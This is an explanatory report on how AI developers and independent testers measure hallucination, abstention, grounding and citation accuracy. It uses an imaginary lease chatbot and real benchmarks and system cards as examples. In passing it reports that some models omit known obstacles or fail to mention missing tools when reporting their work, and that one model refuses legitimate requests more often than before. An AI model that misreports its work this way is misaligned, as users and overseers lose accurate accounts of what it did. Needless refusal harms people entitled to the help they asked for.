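The knowledge cutoff is still worth publishing, especially for companies that use the model without search. For users, the developer should also test directly for outdated answers. It could collect 200 facts that changed on known dates, half before the cutoff and half after, and ask the model about each one with search on and off. The grader would separate current answers, old answers with a date attached, old answers given as current, and abstentions. A tenant would learn far more from a result such as "Gave an outdated rule as current in 26% of tests on rules that had changed" than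 from "knowledge cutoff: January 2026".

### What to say besides "I don't know"

"I don't know" would be an honest reply to the prompt about page 9, but it wouldn't tell the tenant that the page is missing, and she might conclude that the lease has no rule on leaving early. A better reply would be: "Your file ends at page 8, and the contents list puts 'Ending the tenancy' on page 9. Please upload that page, or ask your landlord for a full copy. Pages 1 to 8 don't give a notice period." This reply identifies what is missing, explains how to get it, and states what the available pages show.

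Each of those parts can be wrong, so each needs to be graded. If the contents list doesn't mention page 9, the evidence in the reply is invented. If the chatbot sends her to an office that doesn't keep leases, she wastes an afternoon. A developer who rewards longer abstentions without checking them will encourage the false additions that Jung and Gonen found.

A model can abstain from giving a detail while still treating the thing itself as real. If a tenant asks when a made-up legal doctrine was established, the reply "I don't have a date for the doctrine of reversion nullius" avoids inventing a date but confirms that the doctrine exists. Graders should fail a reply like this on the question of existence.

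When a detail is missing from the question, the model has to choose between asking for it and covering the possibilities. If a tenant asks about a rule that differs between four nations, a short line on each may serve her better than another question. If the answer depends on her type of tenancy, start date and country, asking is better. If every possible detail leads to the same answer, the model should give it. Kirichenko and colleagues give an example where the model must ask. A dog's owner wants to know the dose of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram, but hasn't given the dog's weight.

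For facts that change, the next step should be to consult a regularly updated source. Morris wants AI companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for time-sensitive facts and explain the sources they cite. A product without search can still name the official body that sets the relevant rule and give the date of its information.

### Fields for missing facts

The figures below are for the imaginary lease chatbot, with 200 test prompts of each kind. For changed facts, "noticed" means that the chatbot gave the current answer, gave the old answer with its date, or abstained.

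| Kind of missing fact | Noticed the gap | Noticed it and gave a correct next step or answer | Answered as if nothing were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 170 (85%) | 158 | 30 (15%) |
| Thing that does not exist | 164 (82%) | 140 | 36 (18%) |
| Under-specified question | 130 (65%) | 121 | 70 (35%) |
| File or page not supplied | 168 (84%) | 160 | 32 (16%) |
| Tool unavailable | 176 (88%) | 150 | 24 (12%) |
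| Fact changed after training or shortly before | 148 (74%) | 133 | 52 (26%) |

The rest of the entry gives the conditions and the checks on these figures:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| False alarms | 48 of 1,200 matching prompts with nothing missing (4%) |
| False claims in replies that noticed the gap | 67 of 956 (7%) |
| Instructions | The product's normal instructions, which tell it to name any missing page |
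| File reader | The product's own; half of the incomplete files had no page numbers |
| Tools | 100 prompts with the tool absent, 100 with the tool returning an error |
| Search | On, as in the product; with search off, 94 of 200 changed facts came out as outdated answers given as current |
| Knowledge cutoff | January 2026 |
| Outdated answers by date of change | 12 of 100 for changes before the cutoff, 40 of 100 for changes after it |
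| Repeat test | 50 questions asked daily for 30 days; 9 received conflicting answers although the facts had not changed |
| Share of real requests with something missing | About 5%, from a random sample of 1,000 |

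## Reporting whether answers are grounded in their sources

Even when the chatbot has every page it needs, its answer may not match them.

### One lease, four sentences

Suppose the tenant's lease has ten pages, including these two passages:

> Page 6: The landlord will repair the roof, the boiler and the outside walls.
>
> Page 9: The tenant may end this lease early by giving three months' written notice. The law allows the landlord to hold a deposit of up to eight weeks' rent.

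The last sentence is a mistake by whoever drafted the lease, because the legal limit where she lives is five weeks' rent. The law there also makes landlords return deposits within 14 days, which the lease doesn't mention. The chatbot tells her four things:

| Sentence and citation | Is it true? | Does the lease support it? | Does the cited page support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your landlord must return the deposit within 14 days." (no citation) | Yes | No | No page cited |
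| "Your landlord may hold up to eight weeks' rent as a deposit." (page 9) | No | Yes | Yes |
| "You must give three months' notice." (page 6) | Yes | Yes | No, page 6 is about repairs |
| "The notice must be in writing." (page 12) | Yes | Yes | No, there is no page 12 |

A reviewer who checks only for truth will object to the sentence about eight weeks' rent, which is false but is the only one with a sound citation, and will pass the other three. Comparing the answer with the lease as a whole will reveal only the problem with the 14 days. To find the bad citations, the reviewer has to open the cited pages.

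### Checking an answer claim by claim

A developer can measure grounding in four steps.

1. Split the answer into claims. "You must give three months' notice in writing" contains two, the length of the notice and its form, and a page might support only one of them. Remarks such as "I hope this helps" need no source, so the developer leaves them out.
2. Open the passage that the answer cites for each claim. If the page, document or link doesn't exist, record that separately.
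3. Judge whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The grader should use only the passage, even when they happen to know the law. If the passage fails, they search the other documents, which shows whether the chatbot cited the wrong page or added something that no page contains.
4. Count the results.

The lease supports three of the four claims above (75%). Only one of the three citations supports its claim (33%), and one of the four claims has a citation that supports it (25%). Researchers often call the last two measures citation precision and citation recall.

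Citation precision is easy to inflate. If a chatbot makes four claims to a tenant and correctly cites page 9 for one but gives no source for the other three, its precision is 100%, but she can check only a quarter of what it told her. A note should therefore report both citation precision and the share of claims that have a supporting citation.

It should also give the share of answers in which the documents support every claim, since one invented claim can spoil an otherwise sound answer. This share depends heavily on answer length. If each claim has a 2% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, about 90% of five-claim answers will be fully supported, compared with 67% of twenty-claim answers. The average number of claims per answer should therefore be reported with the share.

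Unsupported claims tend to cluster within answers, because a chatbot that misreads one clause may draw several conclusions from it. A thousand claims from 200 answers are therefore weaker evidence than a thousand claims each from a different answer, so the developer should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole answers.

### FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard

The two best-known public tests of grounding both give the model a text and check whether the text supports its reply. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, which gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, an instruction to use only that document, and a request, such as for a summary or an explanation. A reply fails if it contains any unsupported claim.

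A model could pass such a test by being vague. Asked why revenue fell, it might reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3", which the financial report supports but which doesn't explain the fall. FACTS Grounding counts these replies as failures too.

In December 2025, the test became one of four in a larger suite. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept its prompts but replaced its graders with two newer models, which agreed with human markers on about three quarters of a sample. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash led the original test with 83.6%, whereas the best of 15 more recent models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2% on the new version. Since the prompts are the same, the lower scores are likely due to the change of graders, and scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

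Google built this test, and Gemini models took three of the top four places for grounding. One of the two graders is a Gemini model, and the other is GPT-5, which Cheng and colleagues included to limit bias.

Vectara, which sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs the other test, a leaderboard that dates from 2023 (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). In the current version, each model summarises more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

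Vectara benefits when buyers worry about hallucination, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending the company's products. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but outsiders can't check them by repeating the test because the articles are private.

| | FACTS Grounding, current version | Vectara's leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a request about a supplied document | Summarise a supplied article in at most 20% of its length |
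| Size | 1,719 prompts, about half of them private | More than 7,700 articles, all private |
| Grader | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | Vectara's detection model |
| Published figure | Share of replies that pass | Share of summaries that fail |
| Refusals | Count as failures | Left out, with a separate answer rate |
| Recent results | December 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% | May 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 12.0% |

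The Vectara leaderboard figures in the table are copied from a CodingFleet blog post, *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), so a buyer should confirm them with Vectara.

How refusals are counted can change the results substantially. If a model refuses to summarise 20 of 100 articles and hallucinates in 4 of the other 80, Vectara's method gives a hallucination rate of 5%. Under the FACTS rule, 24 of the 100 replies would fail. Vectara limits the problem by restricting its top-25 chart to models that answered at least 95% of the time.

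### Summaries and open questions

A low hallucination rate on summaries does not reliably predict how a model will answer open questions, because the summary task supplies every fact the model needs. If a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep the deposit when she leaves early, the chatbot has to find the right clause in her lease, combine it with local law, and detect if either is missing.

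Models with similar overall scores on the FACTS suite can differ widely in grounding and in answering closed-book questions. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.0 and 51.3 overall, but o3 scored 36.2% on grounding and 57.1% on closed-book questions, while Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and 30.6%. On these results, Opus 4.5 would be the better choice for answering questions about a supplied document, and o3 for answering factual questions without one. A buyer couldn't tell this from the overall scores. Across all 15 models, the correlation between the two tests is only about 0.33.

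Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-highest grounding score, at 69.9%, but got roughly 64% of the closed-book questions wrong. That error rate is high partly because Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five other models had failed. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the same questions correctly.

Yet Vectara measured a hallucination rate of 13.6% in Gemini 3 Pro's summaries, compared with 3.3% for the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, all reasoning models, were also above 10%. Vectara's prompt forbids the model to infer anything, so these models may have scored badly because they add their own conclusions, some of which may be correct. Even a correct addition could be a serious fault in a summary of a medical record, but the tenant may want the chatbot to work out when her notice would expire.

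Models also hallucinated more on longer and more complex articles in Vectara's test. A developer who quotes a hallucination rate for a tool that summarizes leases should at least measure that rate on leases.

### Legal research tools

Both tests give the model the right document. Most products have to find it first, usually with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search tool selects passages from a collection and the model writes an answer from them. Legal publishers advertised this as a remedy for invented cases. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, claimed to avoid hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content.

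Magesh, Surani and colleagues (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024) tested those claims with 202 questions. Eighty covered general legal research, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of a judgment, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly in advance to avoid the charge that they had chosen ones the products got wrong. They pasted each question into three products and marked the replies by hand. A fourth marker separately assessed 48 replies and chose the same final label 85% of the time.

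Their coding treats correctness and grounding separately. For the question "Does the Constitution protect a right to same sex marriage?", it works like this:

| Reply | Correctness | Grounding | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
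| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Not assessed | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Not assessed | Incomplete |

Magesh and colleagues define "grounded" more strictly than the FACTS test does. A reply that faithfully reports a judgment that a higher court has since overturned would pass FACTS but not their test. Lawyers need the stricter test because a court won't accept an overturned case as authority.

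The last column leaves out incomplete replies and divides the hallucinated ones by the rest.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same overall hallucination rate, but almost half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete replies contained a hallucination. Westlaw's replies were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which created more opportunities for error.

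All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. The questions were deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues don't present their figures as error rates for everyday legal work. They tested whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, and rates of 17% to 33% show that it had not.

Whether the vendors' promises were true depended on how they defined "hallucination". When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it linked to a real case by another judge. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrowest sense. The chatbot's citation of page 6 for the tenant's notice period would also meet that standard, because the lease has a page 6.

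Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case, possibly because its software removes citations to cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the filter would improve citation precision but leave the false statement in place, with no source to check it against.

### The vendors' replies, and tests since

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to its Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a much smaller collection of practical guides. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that this product and Lexis+ AI were too different to compare fairly. The objection was fair, and Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access. But the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

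LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) emphasised that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI. The company has since become more careful. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* found that LexisNexis had changed "Hallucination-Free" citations to "Trustworthy" ones in the title of a blog post. Before the change, at least one litigant had quoted the original promise to a court to defend a faulty filing, and the attorney was fined $3,500.

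Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version with the same range of error rates, but the tests date from spring 2024. LLRX calls the results outdated and says today's tools are much better. There appears to be no independent retest of the products that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters now sell, so a buyer should neither rely on the old rates nor assume that the problem has gone away.

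The closest substitute covers other companies. For its *VLAIR* (2025), the testing company Vals AI put 200 American legal research questions to Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, and compared them with lawyers. Alexi reported in a press release that it scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers scored 71%. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Because companies can withhold their results, the published ones may overstate the industry's accuracy.

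beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief whose author had used CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters product. One brief can't establish an error rate, but this one shows that lawyers still need to open the cited cases.

### Sources for news answers

News is harder to check than a lease because an assistant may draw on many publishers, and the user can't always open the original. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters assess answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters came from 18 countries and worked in 14 languages.

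AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. At least a quarter of all answers therefore had a significant problem but no major inaccuracy, and a test of factual accuracy alone would have missed them.

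Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant. EBU (2025) attributes this largely to poor sourcing. A buyer who saw only the 76% figure could not tell whether Gemini was inventing news or failing to credit it properly, and the two faults need different remedies.

A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists several kinds of bad sourcing that are useful categories for a reliability note. They include invented links, false claims about whether a source is available, and wrong credit for syndicated material, such as crediting a newspaper with a news agency's report. A source can also be real but hard to open. The developer should count citations to such sources as "could not check", since calling them supported or invented would be a guess.

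The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, although the EBU and BBC caution against directly comparing the results from all the broadcasters with those of that study. No repeat of the international study seems to have appeared in 2026. Full Fact's daily test of chatbots that year used different questions and criteria, so it can't show whether sourcing has improved.

### When the search fails first

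A chatbot can summarise a passage accurately and still mislead the user if its search tool retrieved the wrong passage. Suppose a housing charity's chatbot searches a library of guides to answer a tenant in England and finds the Scottish guide. Every claim in the answer matches its citation, but the rules don't apply to her.

Magesh and colleagues compared each product's hallucinated replies with the list of documents that its search had returned. They estimated how often each cause contributed:

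| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant source | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply, for example because it came from the wrong jurisdiction | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model misread or misreasoned from the text | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model went along with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one reply can have several causes. The researchers could see which documents the search returned but not the exact passages the model received, so the figures rest partly on their judgement. Even so, the figures suggest that better search would probably help Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool needs a different fix because it often had relevant documents and misread them.

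Some search failures come from matching words instead of meaning. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. Another test question was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss in a case about a plane crash. The issue was negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI found guidance on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

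A developer can measure search separately by writing questions for which it already knows the right passage and recording what the search returns. Suppose it asks 200 such questions. The search finds the right passage for 170, only wrong passages for 22, and nothing for 8. The chatbot then gives fully supported answers to 136 of the 170 questions with the right passage, or 80%. This means 68% of the 200 questions get both the right passage and a fully supported answer.

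For the 22 questions with wrong passages, the grader needs to see the known right passage as well as the retrieved text. If the chatbot answers 14 of them from the wrong document, a grader who sees only the retrieved text may pass most of those answers. For the 8 questions with no result, the chatbot should say that it found nothing, as it should for a missing page.

The developer can also rerun the test with the right passage supplied by hand. If the share of fully supported answers rises from 68% to 80%, the search tool accounts for the 12-point difference. If it hardly rises, a better search tool won't help much.

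FACTS tests search separately and gives every model the same search engine, Brave. This makes the comparison between models fair, but the result doesn't describe a product with a different search tool. A company that adds its own documents to a chatbot has to repeat the retrieval test, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Fields for grounding

These entries are for the imaginary lease chatbot, based on 200 answers from randomly chosen conversations in which the tenant had uploaded a lease.

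| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Meaning of "supported" | The uploaded or retrieved text states the claim or directly implies it |
| Grader | Two housing advisers, who agreed on 91% of the claims that both marked |
| Length | 1,000 claims, an average of 5 per answer |
| Claims that the documents support | 930 (93%) |
| Claims that the documents contradict | 20 (2%) |
| Claims that the documents do not address | 50 (5%) |
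| Answers with every claim supported | 156 of 200 (78%, plus or minus 5.7 points) |
| Vague or evasive replies | 6 of 200, counted as failures |
| Claims with at least one supporting citation | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| Citations that support their claim | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Citations to the wrong passage or document | 64 of 800 (8%) |
| Citations to a source that does not exist | 16 of 800 (2%) |
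| Citations that the grader could not open | None; all sources were uploaded files or public guides |
| Supported claims that were false | 9 of 930 (1%), mostly errors in the leases |

The retrieval results come from the separate test of 200 questions with known passages:

| Result of the search | Questions | What the chatbot then did |
|---|---|---|
| Found the right passage | 170 (85%) | 136 fully supported answers; 34 with at least one unsupported claim |
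| Found only wrong passages | 22 (11%) | Answered from the wrong passage 14 times; noticed the problem 8 times |
| Found nothing | 8 (4%) | Said so 5 times; answered from memory 3 times |
| Right passage supplied by hand | 200 | 160 fully supported answers (80%) |

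## How developers' published figures compare with independent tests

OpenAI's main published test of hallucination uses conversations from ChatGPT, which outside testers don't have. Artificial Analysis asks hard factual questions that few users would ask, and has models answer them from memory. The two tests can give very different hallucination rates for the same model without either being wrong.

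### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It reports how often Astra made any factual error in them and how often it repeated the flagged error. Suppose the tenant had flagged an earlier model's reply that said her notice period was two months instead of three. If Astra also answered "two months", its reply would count under both measures. If it answered "three months, to the landlord's solicitor", and the lease mentions no solicitor, the reply would count only under the first.

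OpenAI reports that Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when the models did little reasoning, and shows the rates in a chart. It warns that these rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the test conversations are especially prone to hallucination. A buyer can conclude that Astra handles known problem cases better than Sol, but can't tell from these rates how often it will give a wrong answer in ordinary use.

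The company's launch post did give a number, but the number changed twice in about a day, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune article that compares archived copies of the post.

| Copy of the post | GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate | Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |
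| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 4.7 |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. That could reasonably explain a change in a score of 80%, but a few points could be most of a 4.2% error rate. Random variation also seems unlikely because both models' rates fell in the same update and later returned to exactly their old values. OpenAI probably replaced one complete set of results with another and then restored the original.

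Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card has "barely any details" about the internal hallucination test and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't calculate how precise the published rate is. A rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points with 500 items and about 0.6 points with 5,000.

The post also has a disclaimer that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning OpenAI tried several reasoning settings and reported the best result. This favours the model even when the settings make no difference. Suppose its true error rate is 4% at all five settings, and OpenAI tests each on a separate sample of 500 prompts. By chance alone, the lowest of the five results would average about 3%.

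The health results in the same system card show how much more OpenAI could disclose. For each model, it gives the average answer length and the score with and without an adjustment for length. When OpenAI found that a misconfiguration had affected Astra's health scores, it corrected them and recorded the change in a dated log. Anthropic also logged changes to its card for Claude Fable 5, including a correction to the effort level at which the model had done best on one test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that he would like such explanations to become normal whenever a company revises a score.

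### What OpenAI reports about abstention and missing tools

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives SimpleQA results from which readers could estimate how often two versions of GPT-5 abstained. The August version had an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 49%, and the October version had 44% and 52%.

If OpenAI divided the errors by all the questions, as it did in its blog post on hallucination, the two versions abstained on about 5% and 4% of them. If it divided by only the questions attempted, they abstained on about 10% and 8%. A one-line definition of the error rate would have shown which pair of figures is correct.

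The hallucination section of the Astra card includes only the test on flagged conversations. The same is true of two shorter OpenAI cards that followed in October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. An error rate on flagged conversations doesn't show whether a model made fewer mistakes because it knew more or because it abstained more often. Still, OpenAI may have had a good reason to move away from SimpleQA, since obscure trivia is a poor guide to ordinary use.

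The Astra card includes a missing-facts test in which the model needs to search but the search tool is unavailable. A reply fails if it doesn't tell the user about the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. The text gives only this ratio, and the rates are shown in a chart. A tenfold difference could mean 50% against 5%, or 1% against 0.1%, and a buyer would care much more about the first case.

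OpenAI ran this test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage deceptive replies. The result is therefore useful to companies that build on the bare model, but ChatGPT users may see fewer failures.

A newer model doesn't necessarily improve on this behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) compares GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that both new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A lease chatbot with this fault might fail to open page 9 and answer from the other pages without mentioning the problem.

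### GPT-6.2 and the limits of flagged conversations

A week later, OpenAI released a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT, and this time it gave results for several kinds of questions. Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2*, a French news report, says hallucinations fell sharply on prompts where users had previously reported factual errors. Error rates on other factual questions, and on medicine, law and finance, were about the same as for GPT-6 Sol.

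This is the best available evidence for interpreting the Astra result. A model can improve greatly on flagged conversations and hardly at all elsewhere. The selection effect described earlier may partly explain this, since the old model would get some of the flagged questions right on a second try. OpenAI may also have trained the new model to fix the kinds of errors users report. A developer that publishes only the result on flagged conversations leaves out the comparison most users need.

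According to *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (Schock, 2026), an AI-assisted German article, OpenAI acknowledges that none of these tests shows how often errors occur in everyday use. Schock also reports that the model refuses legitimate requests slightly more often than before. If refusals counted as error-free answers, they would lower the hallucination rate, so OpenAI should report refusals alongside that rate.

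### The dispute over GPT-5.5

Artificial Analysis reportedly measured an accuracy of 57% and an AA hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Anyone quoting these figures should confirm them with Artificial Analysis, but they show how easy it is to misread such a rate.

Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly and 37 wrongly, and it gave a partial answer or abstained on the other 6. The 86% is the share of wrong answers among the 43 questions it did not get right, not among all 100.

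The model was right more often than it was wrong, but the criticism is still serious because users of a model that rarely abstains get little warning when it lacks the knowledge to answer. A reliability note could most clearly summarize the result as "37 wrong answers per 100 hard questions, without search", followed by the number of abstentions.

OpenAI's own figures from the same period sound much better. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a site that tracks companies' claims, lists two for GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI says the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged.

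These claims don't contradict the 86% figure, because they concern GPT-5.5 Instant, not GPT-5.5, and come from OpenAI's internal test set. They are also reductions given without a starting rate, so a fall of 52.5% could be from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%. A company that advertises a reduction in errors should publish the error rates before and after.

### Anthropic's figures for Claude

Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8. The new model reportedly had a net score of 0.49 on the public AA-Omniscience questions, and Anthropic reportedly found it more accurate than Opus 4.8 but more prone to hallucination. Both results are worth checking against the full card before relying on them.

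A model that abstains less can raise its net score while giving more wrong answers. Suppose an old model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 35. The new one answers 65 correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 15. Its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) rises from 35 to 45, but it also gives five more wrong answers. Anthropic deserves credit if it reported both changes, since the net score alone would have shown only the improvement.

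The net score also doesn't show how often a model gives wrong answers. A model could score 0.49, or 49 on the scale used by Artificial Analysis, with 70% correct and 21% wrong, or with 55% correct and 6% wrong. The AA hallucination rate would be 70% in the first case and 13% in the second.

Artificial Analysis had published 600 questions from the first version of its test, and a net score near 49 on that many questions has a margin of error of about 6 points. Claude Opus 5.5 later scored 48 on version 1.1, which had different and generally harder questions, so this score doesn't show that it was no better than Opus 5. The independent figures for Opus 5.5 are more useful on their own. Its accuracy of 66% and net score of 48 imply that it answered about 18% of the questions wrongly.

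In some cards, Anthropic has published more detailed results on missing facts than its competitors. For Claude Mythos Preview, it tested unavailable tools, missing context and false premises separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview outperformed every other Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure. AbstentionBench covers some of the same faults, but Kirichenko and colleagues published it in 2025, so it offers no independent check on these newer models.

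The opening summaries of Anthropic's cards are much less specific. In the one for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also acknowledges that Sonnet 5 is less well aligned than its more capable recent models. A housing charity considering Sonnet 5 for work on leases should look in the body of the card for a result on missing files, because better recall of facts would be little help when page 9 is absent.

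### Google's strong scores and limited disclosure

Google reportedly declined to give a hallucination rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its newer models have done very well in outside tests of factual recall, so this may not mean the company had something to hide. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on AA-Omniscience, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest AA hallucination rate.

Google would probably benefit from publishing its own rates and definitions. If its cards gave each model's rate and the formula, readers wouldn't have to find the original test to catch mistakes like the one in the news article, which apparently gave Argon's rate for Carbon.

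Google has been more open about grounding. Its researchers published FACTS scores for its own models and its competitors', even though Gemini 3 Pro did worse on grounding than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. But these results are in a research paper, and a person choosing a chatbot would have to know the paper exists to find them.

Good recall doesn't guarantee good sourcing either. Poor sourcing was the main reason for Gemini's bad result in the EBU and BBC study of news answers, though the study tested an earlier version of the product and may be unfair to Gemini 4. A buyer should ask Google for a current test of citations, because a high score on AA-Omniscience can't show whether the problem remains.

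### xAI and Meta

xAI discloses little about its models, as its score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index showed, so buyers have to rely more on outside tests. Grok 4 did poorly on Vectara's leaderboard and in Kalai and colleagues' test, which penalized wrong answers, but newer versions have replaced it and may not have the same faults.

In 2025, Meta faced reports that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version instead of the one it released. The company denied this, but Forlini recounts that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that Meta had "fudged" the results. The episode concerned general benchmarks, but the same practice would make a reliability note worthless, so the note should give the exact version tested and say whether the public can use it.

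### One model with two scores

OpenAI reported in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. This test, from the ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The foundation also measured 99.9%, but on the same day it measured 62.7% for the same model with different software around it.

This surrounding software, called a harness, controls which tools the model has and what it can remember as it works. The foundation got the lower score with its standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and the higher score with a harness that included features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory.

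Both figures are correct, but a headline that gave only one would mislead some readers. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models, because competing models were tested under the same conditions. A company whose product will use Astra with OpenAI's memory features may find 99.9% more relevant.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure factual reliability, but a lease chatbot's published and independent results could differ in a similar way. If the developer's software automatically gives the model the file's page count, the model might detect most missing pages. An outsider who tests the model without that software could find that it misses many of them.

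### Finding the cause of a gap

Suppose the developer of the lease chatbot reports that 4% of its answers are wrong, and an outside tester reports a hallucination rate of 60%. The tester's model answered 50 of 100 hard questions correctly, got 30 wrong and abstained on 20. The 60% is the AA hallucination rate, which divides the 30 wrong answers by the 50 questions the model didn't answer correctly. Switching to the developer's measure, which divides by all 100 questions, already reduces the rate to 30%.

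The tester then turns on search, as in the product, and the share of wrong answers falls to 12%. On 500 randomly chosen questions from real users, it falls to 5%. The remaining one-point difference could be due to chance if the developer also used 500 questions. Nobody has published a false figure in this example, and almost the entire gap comes from the choice of measure, settings and questions.

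Real cases are harder because outsiders can rarely repeat every step, but a buyer can still look for the same causes.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 showed a large improvement on flagged conversations but little change on other factual questions, so results can depend heavily on which questions are used. Before comparing two rates, a buyer should check whether the questions came from ordinary use, reported failures or a deliberately difficult test.

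**Settings.** In *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI explains that it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort but safety evaluations at the lowest settings available to users, because these cover most usage. Each choice is sensible for its purpose, but a buyer who combines an accuracy score with a safety result may be looking at two rather different configurations of a model.

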